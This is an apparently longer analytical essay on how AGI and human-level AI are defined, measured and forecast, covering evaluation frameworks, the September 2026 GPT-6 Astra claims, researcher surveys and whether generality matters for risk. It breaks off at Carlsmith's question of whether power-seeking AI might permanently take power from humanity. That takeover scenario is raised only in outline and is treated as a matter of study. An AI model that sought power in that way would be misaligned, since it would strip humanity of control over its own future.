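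In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later group at the same company (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They want the sample to be broad, but they also want its members to have the knowledge people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling.

Most recent definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues think a robot body would make a system more general but shouldn't be a precondition for AGI. Older tests often required one. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, describes the "coffee test", which is based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that engineers would never build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar home. A language model without a robot body would fail this test even if it outperformed every accountant in the world.

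Tools and time also affect the result. Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have the same instructions and tools as the machine. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Taking tools away can be just as misleading. Morris and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because it would replace that driver. Time matters because a system that fixes a software bug perfectly in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours to do it equally well.

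The last choice is how to combine the results. An average lets strong subjects make up for weak ones. A rule based on the weakest subject doesn't, but most people could fail it even if the bar in each subject were only the human median. Burnell and colleagues divide human thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and one profile they describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten. Half of all people are above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be higher. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would meet the standard.

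### As good as people, or working as people do

"Human-level" and "human-like" are easy to confuse. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) defines human-like intelligence as thinking the way people do, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as people do. Neither implies the other. Deep Blue played chess as well as the best humans by searching far more positions than a person could, and a program organised like a human mind might play badly.

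Morris and colleagues judge a system only by its level of ability. Their first principle is to ignore how the system achieves it, so an AGI need not understand anything or be conscious. Subasioglu and Subasioglu prefer to look at how a system is organised. Like Chollet, they object that a test score reflects both the capacity to learn and exposure to the material, so an intelligent person can fail an exam in a subject she has never studied.

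How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that needs its letters translated into Portuguese can check the translations and need not care how the system learned the language. The objection is stronger when people use a score to predict how a system will do on untested tasks.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, similarly worries that exams designed to tell one person from another don't test the basic abilities that all their test-takers share. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a pedestrian from a photograph of one on the side of a bus. A human who passes can almost certainly do this, but a machine that passes may not be able to.

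### Counting jobs

Nilsson's "employment test", from 2005, measures progress by the share of jobs on a list of human occupations that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI considered the employment test more demanding than both the coffee test and Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as other students do and get a degree.

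The test has a clear standard, since the machine only has to do the work as well as the people employers already pay to do it. It is less clear whether to count occupations or workers. If a town has ten occupations and one of them employs half the workers, a machine that can do only that job covers 10% of the occupations but 50% of the employment.

The result also depends on whether the tester counts jobs or tasks. Suppose each job in the town has twenty tasks, and a machine can do nineteen of them. It can do 95% of the work but can't fill any of the jobs. Employers would probably rearrange the work so that a few people did the remaining task from every job. Davis similarly says that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. The employment test holds the jobs fixed, so it may be a poor guide to how employers would use the machine.

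The count does not measure generality either. A thousand specialised machines could together do every job on Nilsson's list, and the share would be the same as for one machine that could do them all. The count tests general ability only if a single system must do all the jobs.

### Performance by breadth

Morris and colleagues measure performance and breadth separately, using a grid with six levels of performance and two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general". The examples below come from their paper, and the assessments of general systems date from September 2023.

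| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing small online tasks for Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
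| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the models as "Emerging AGI".

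Under this arrangement, "AGI" means something different from "human-level AI", because an Emerging AGI has the breadth but not the level of a trained adult. Existing definitions of AGI are up to three levels apart on the grid. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about chatbots at Emerging, Legg's definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do) at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional.

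The grid is hard to apply because a system's level depends on what "most" means. Suppose a hypothetical system scores at the 95th, 92nd, 91st, 60th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults on five tasks. It is Expert if "most" means three of the five, Competent if it means four, and only Emerging if it means all five. Morris and colleagues hesitate to set a figure, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They recommend a benchmark that testers would keep extending, but don't provide one.

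*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging claims about AGI, rates the grid highly for treating breadth explicitly. It finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified, and objects that no fixed procedure governs later changes to the levels or the choice of tests. The laboratory that wrote the framework also builds AI systems, and it would have a large influence on both.

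The grid divides breadth much less finely than performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose graded levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. This is a sensible correction, because a system that could do forty kinds of office work and nothing else would fit neither of the grid's two columns well.

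### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and produces a number. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and states that this definition is about human-level AI. The paper therefore treats AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, and includes breadth in human level.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis of test results. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower ones. For reasoning, finding a hidden rule is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to feedback 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7 on reasoning, losing 2 points on finding a hidden rule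 and 1 on adapting to feedback. Graders can assess each ability by hand, with sample questions and the best tests available at the time. The total is the sum of the ten scores, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
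| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A system earns no points for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics, and a system that proved new theorems every day would also get 10. The total therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers.

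Both models score zero for storing long-term memories. One test in this domain is whether a system can summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Because the scores are added, a system with a zero here and perfect scores elsewhere would still reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit it, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

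Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison suits multiplying the ten ability scores better than adding them. But if they had multiplied the scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. Under a milder change, with memory storage worth 30 points and the other nine abilities sharing the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 44%. The team accepts that other weights could be reasonable. Some of theirs are hard to justify for a definition of AGI, since recognising speech is worth 4 points and planning only 1.

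The distinction between human-level and human-like also applies to the list. AI developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by having it read a long text, such as all its earlier notes, every time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Any performance test would reveal such a failure. But if the workaround succeeded, Morris and colleagues would have to count the result as memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might still consider the underlying ability missing.

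Burnell and colleagues cite *A Definition of AGI* among earlier efforts that neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism is more serious, because a claim to measure human level requires measurements of humans. In that paper, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures.

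Burnell and colleagues would score each of the ten faculties separately, with no total, by the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms on tests its developers have not seen. They can't yet do this for a real system because they find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores end with GPT-5, so they don't cover the models of late 2026.

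### The jagged profile

GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories illustrate what researchers call a jagged profile, ability far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. People's abilities usually vary less and more predictably. Someone who can solve differential equations, for example, can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before.

As long as people imagined machines with a human pattern of abilities, they could treat several definitions of AGI as equivalent, because a machine "as good as a person" would also be able to hold most jobs, pass most exams and learn most skills. If a system's percentile is the same in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties and rises steadily, its average and its weakest faculty will pass the human median at the same time. But if a system is at the 95th percentile in eight faculties and the 5th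 in the other two, its average is the 77th percentile. It is then well above human level when judged by its average and far below when judged by its weakest faculty. Whether it could hold most jobs depends on how many jobs need either of the two weak faculties, which could be nearly all of them if one is remembering what happened yesterday.

The unevenness also appears within a single kind of work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas where errors are common, and says a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users can't tell in advance where errors are likely.

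People can often compensate for their own weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D at midterm and then works harder. It argues that current AI models lack some of the abilities this requires, and that they fail in ways that mislead people about what the models will do next. A percentile rank can hide differences in reliability. Two translators might both rank at the median of their profession, one because all her work is middling and the other because his is usually superb and occasionally nonsense, and that difference would matter to a publisher.

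### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

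This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that he had said in March that AGI "has already been achieved". According to TechSpot, he based the earlier claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Because AGI has no fixed definition, he could announce it twice on different grounds.

The AGI Society, associated with the research field's conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

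Some of the strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the tests that Chollet began. The system gets no instructions, so it must find out how an unfamiliar environment works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. This comes closer to testing the ability to learn than an exam does. Astra scored 62.7% in one setting and 99.9% in another, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human in ARC Prize's comparison.

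The two scores belong to the same model and differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike, and the higher one from a harness that keeps Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but there is a good case for using the higher one to compare it with people, since a person solving a puzzle remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. Even the higher score would show only that Astra is excellent at one kind of learning. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and says that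 full marks on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is one.

The other results that the AGI Society collected range widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures alone don't establish a jagged profile, because the tests may not be equally hard for people. No one can convert them into a percentile of skilled adults or a share of jobs, either. The Society also distinguished Astra's abilities from those of related models. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

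The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus referred to ten varied tasks he had set out with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

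Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but Forrester thinks several of his ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right that the two standards differ, but Marcus did not invent demanding tasks in response to Astra. Morris and colleagues had already discussed his 2022 list, which included writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. His objection to Huang also holds regardless of the ten tasks, because Huang gave no standard.

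Astra's status under the definitions with a stated standard is as follows.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 already met it |
| Coffee test | No | Astra is software without a body |
| Employment test, for all jobs | No | Cleaning and many other jobs need a body; the share it could do is unknown |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Cannot be applied yet | No agreed list of tasks, and no figure for "most" |
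| 100% on the ten-domain score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not established | The published scores end with GPT-5 |
| Above the human median in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Cannot be applied yet | Good tests of several faculties are missing |

Astra clearly meets only one definition, and that definition is too weak to support talk of a new era, since systems three years older met it too. The definitions it clearly fails require physical work, which Brockman and Huang may not have had in mind. It is unknown whether Astra meets the definitions closest to what most people mean by "human-level", because nobody has finished the tests or collected the necessary human results.

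Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was judging Astra by whether it matched all human cognitive abilities, which is the strictest form of the weakest-result rule. He is probably right about a jagged system, but an employer couldn't tell from one such failure how many jobs Astra could do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

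Brockman could make his claim testable by adding the details it leaves out. He might say that Astra does at least 90% of the tasks on a published list better than the median office worker, with its usual tools and within one working day. Independent testers could then give the list to Astra and to a few hundred office workers.

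## How the definition changes a forecast

Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without defining it, but anyone who surveys hundreds of people about when it will arrive has to specify the event. Forecasts therefore offer a test of whether the terms in this debate are interchangeable. If two phrases name the same event, swapping them should hardly change the forecast. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, a small change of wording has moved the forecast by more than half a century.

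### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first released in January 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and gave two versions of the question to different random groups.

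One version of the question, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both versions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

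Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor.

The order of the dates is stranger than the gap between them. If machines can do every task, they can operate on a patient, explain the risks to her beforehand, decide when to stop and write up the notes. Coordinating all this is also a task, so no part of the surgeon's occupation needs a person. HLMI should therefore bring full or very nearly full automation of labor. Full automation is less certain to bring HLMI, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but the respondents rated it much less likely.

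AI Impacts has found the same gap in every survey since the first, which it reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts took in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew its list from. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

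Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later. Some of this may be noise, since the early samples had only 352 and 738 people. Still, the forecasts should have moved together if both terms described the same event.

### Framing or meaning

The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same, as the same survey shows. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

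The gap between tasks and occupations remains when the question format stays the same, so this effect doesn't explain it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

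Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This assumption should make the HLMI date earlier, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. If fear of disruption alone accounted for the drop from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think it about 93% likely that a war or some other disaster would prevent the machines from being developed.

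The second difference is a more promising explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about midwives or plumbers will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of office work, even though both definitions include midwifery. If this is the explanation, many people who gave a date for HLMI were forecasting something narrower than its definition.

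Adamczewski found that opinion on full automation was also polarised. One large group thought it almost impossible by 2100 and another thought it almost certain, but opinion on HLMI did not split this way. Averaging hides such a split. If 45% of people see no chance by 2100 and the rest are sure, the average is 55%, which nobody believes. The two groups may have read the question differently, or they may have read it the same way and disagreed about what robots will be able to do.

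Adamczewski treats the two questions as one and merges the answers. Together with some changes to the statistics, this gives a 50% chance by 2073. Merging makes sense if the gap is purely a framing effect, since neither wording is then more correct than the other. If people understood the two questions differently, 2073 is a forecast of neither event. He is only moderately confident in this step, but he has a good reason for wanting a single figure. He found that other writers report the HLMI date far more often than the later one, so most readers never learn about the gap.

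Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to "human level" their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this milestone doesn't require breadth, because each researcher considered only one area.

So researchers don't treat these descriptions as interchangeable, even when they are logically almost equivalent. This doesn't show that each description refers to a different kind of machine. It also doesn't show how the word "AGI" affects forecasts, because neither question uses it. To test that, a survey would have to give two random groups the same definition, headed "AGI" for one group and "human-level AI" for the other. Any difference in dates would then come from what the names suggest. A survey could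 also show some people both existing questions and ask them to reconcile their answers. Anyone who moved the two dates together would be acknowledging that the wording had affected their answers. Those who kept the dates apart could explain what an occupation involves besides its tasks.

### Lower and higher bars

Other forecasts use definitions that do set different standards, sometimes under the same name. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey from 2012 and 2013 since reposted, also asked about "HLMI", but its definition only required a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine could meet that standard and still be worse than people at a third of all professions, or cost ten times as much as the workers it matched. Either failing would disqualify it under AI Impacts' definition.

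Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored for accuracy, has two questions on AGI that deliberately use different standards. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass several tests at a computer, including a Turing test (passing for a person in conversation), a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The one on the "first general AI system" requires a longer and more hostile Turing test, programming problems and a physical task, assembling a model car from instructions. In late July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second, a difference of about four years.

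Both dates are well before AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI. One reason, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, is that a forecasting site needs checkable criteria, which are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and so easier to meet. A system with a jagged profile could meet every criterion and still be unable to hold most jobs. The forecasts also came from different people at different times, so the ten years between 2032 and 2042 can't all be due to the definition.

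The Forecasting Research Institute sets a high bar in its AGI question, requiring a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It regularly surveys the panel described in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which includes computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In the results published in June 2026, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

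Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. Taking that into account, a 50% chance by 2050 becomes roughly 40%, so the experts' unconditional 50% date must be later than 2050. Their 2050 date is therefore not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042.

The institute's AGI is also hard to compare with HLMI. It excludes physical work, which HLMI includes, so it should be easier to build. But its 90th-percentile standard may make it harder, since "human workers" in the HLMI definition could mean average ones. We can't tell from the wording alone which should come first. The respondents also differ, because the panel includes economists, whom AI Impacts did not recruit.

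With a looser definition, forecasters can conclude that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to put much trust in the percentages, but respondents had to decide for themselves how wide "a wide range" is, a choice they would not have under a definition that says "every occupation".

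### Eight families of definition

Sarma and colleagues sort the definitions used by forecasters and companies into eight families. The last column of the table shows how each family relates to breadth, level and agency.

| Family | What the AI has to do | What the definition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above | Breadth and level |
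| HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's sense | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Breadth and level |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the best professionals | Breadth and level |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the core mental abilities | Breadth and level |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals in many domains, choosing its own methods | Agency and breadth |
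| Recursive self-improvement | All or nearly all of AI research and development | Level in one field |
| Scientific research automation | The whole research process, at expert level or above | Level in one kind of work |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect on the world |

Only the first four families come close to "human-level AI", and even among those, the human level ranges from that of a typical worker to that of the best living expert. A forecast from one of the last three could come true without any machine that could be called "general". For example, an AI that took over all of AI research might be unable to do a company's accounts.

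Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that forecasters confuse: when a capability first exists, when people put it to wide use, and when it visibly changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so the old delays may be a poor guide.

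This distinction doesn't explain the gap in AI Impacts' surveys, because AI Impacts asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The review by Sarma and colleagues wrongly describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. It also attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts survey. The review states that language models wrote most of its first draft, but a human reader could easily make the second mistake, since both surveys use the abbreviation HLMI.

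### Narrower milestones

Some forecasters now avoid the problem by predicting narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of steps that ends well beyond human level. The series includes TED-AI, but an earlier step is the "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a company building advanced AI. This milestone concerns one occupation in one kind of firm, so nobody has to decide which tasks count as general, and the firm could tell whether it had been reached by checking whether it still needs its programmers.

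AI Impacts' data suggest that forecasts of concrete tasks are steadier than forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation moved 48. This is partly because respondents expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large change.

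Forecasters still disagree when a milestone is clearly defined, though. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous problems in mathematics. That event is easy to define, yet Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. They conclude that definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but that people with the same training and data still differ widely once the definition is fixed.

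Forecasts of narrow milestones are also useful for fewer questions. A date for the automated coder would help someone who wants to know how soon AI might speed up its own development, but it would be of little use to a hospital deciding when to stop training surgeons. The hospital would need a forecast for surgery, which AI Impacts has asked for in every survey since 2016.

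## Whether generality matters for risk

A catastrophe caused by AI would come through particular kinds of work, such as breaking into a power company's computers or designing a virus. One argument is that generality therefore matters less to the risk than level of ability. People who worry about such catastrophes often say they fear AGI, but they might be able to ignore the term.

1. The harm a system can do depends on how good it is in the domains that give power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and weapons.
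2. A system can reach human level in one of those domains while failing at most other things.
3. A system that does many things, but all of them badly, can do little harm.
4. So a system's level in those domains tells us more about the danger than its generality does.

If the premises are right, generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, but it could still matter a great deal. A machine that is excellent at hacking could be dangerous even if it can't cook, and a machine that does everything badly would not be dangerous. Similarly, some people who never smoked get lung cancer and most smokers don't, yet smoking is the main cause of the disease. To show that generality matters little, one would also have to show that it adds little danger to a system that is already good at hacking.

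### Four kinds of system

| | Below human level | At or above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A chess program that loses to beginners | A pocket calculator; an imagined program that designs deadly viruses and does nothing else |
| General | The chatbots of 2023 | An imagined system that does any desk job as well as a trained person |

Nearly everyone in this debate would call the imagined office worker dangerous, but it has both breadth and a high level of ability, so we can't use it to tell which of the two matters for risk. Systems with only one of these properties are more useful for that.

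The calculator and the virus designer are in the same cell because both are narrow and both outperform people at their one task, but only the virus designer could help someone kill millions. Human-level ability is therefore a poor sign of danger unless we also know the domain. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction within science. In a comment in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he says he is "pretty fine" with a system that proves the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He is less happy about one that designs nanomachinery, because he thinks only nanomachinery could lead to decisive influence over the world. He also calls the two tasks different orders of problem, so difficulty may be part of his reason.

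According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for systems like the virus designer, which are superhuman in restricted uses and far below people elsewhere. She uses the idea to criticise the assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level general ones and then to superintelligence. Anyone who waited for a human-level general system before taking precautions would act too late if a dangerous savant came first.

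The chatbots of 2023 support the claim that breadth at a low level does little harm. They and the models that followed could attempt almost any task involving text. Yet in April 2025, OpenAI still judged in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, that even its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company was judging its own products, though it did report the opposite about a later model.

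However, whether a level of ability is low depends on who would use the system. A model reaches one of OpenAI's biological thresholds if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model could do that and still seem mediocre to a professional virologist. Scale matters too. A swindler who fools one person in ten thousand will find few victims, but a program with the same success rate will find a thousand if it messages ten million people. So the claim about harmless breadth holds only if "badly" means badly by the standards of the people who would use the system or fall for it.

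### A specialist with a minimum of breadth

An early version of the argument appeared in 2014 in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes a hypothetical model with three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, in which a system's power is the product of its three scores. The post then assumes that the following three systems take equal effort to build.

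| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplication favours balanced systems, because one very low score pulls down the whole product. The specialist has more power here only because the example assumes that its main ability takes little effort to improve. The same effort gives the balanced system 30 points in total and the specialist 110. If every point took the same effort, a developer could spread 110 points evenly, at about 37 each, and get a power of about 49,000, nearly twenty times the specialist's.

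The post gives two reasons why specialist ability might be easier to achieve than general ability. Improving the spatial ability of a socially gifted mind might upset a delicate balance in it, and self-improvement might be easier for a system in a narrow domain. The post also points out that by 2014 programs had won at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, and cars could drive themselves, all without general intelligence, while hopes for general intelligence had been disappointed since 1956. That record looks different now, because developers train broad language models first and get much specialised skill from those models.

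A developer could also try to combine specialists. If a (100, 5, 5) system and a (5, 100, 5) system merged perfectly, they would make a (100, 100, 5) system with a power of 50,000. In the post's example, they merge badly into a (21, 21, 5) system with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. Assuming such a bad merger is pessimistic, since companies and armies combine human specialists with at least some success.

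Even in this model, a system that scores zero on any of the three abilities has no power. The post therefore suggests that the most dangerous AI might combine "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability, though it still maintains that general systems deserve the most worry. A reader commented that a human owner can supply the missing minimum, which is one reason some people distrust even AI that works only as a tool. The virus designer, for example, needs no social intelligence if its owner can order the supplies and lie about what they are for.

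Another reader thought the post didn't need to prove that general intelligence is hard to build. In this reader's view, a reasonable chance that a dangerous narrow system will arrive before a dangerous general one is enough reason to worry more about narrow systems.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the idea its most careful form. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He didn't define the dangerous systems as AGI, but by three properties:

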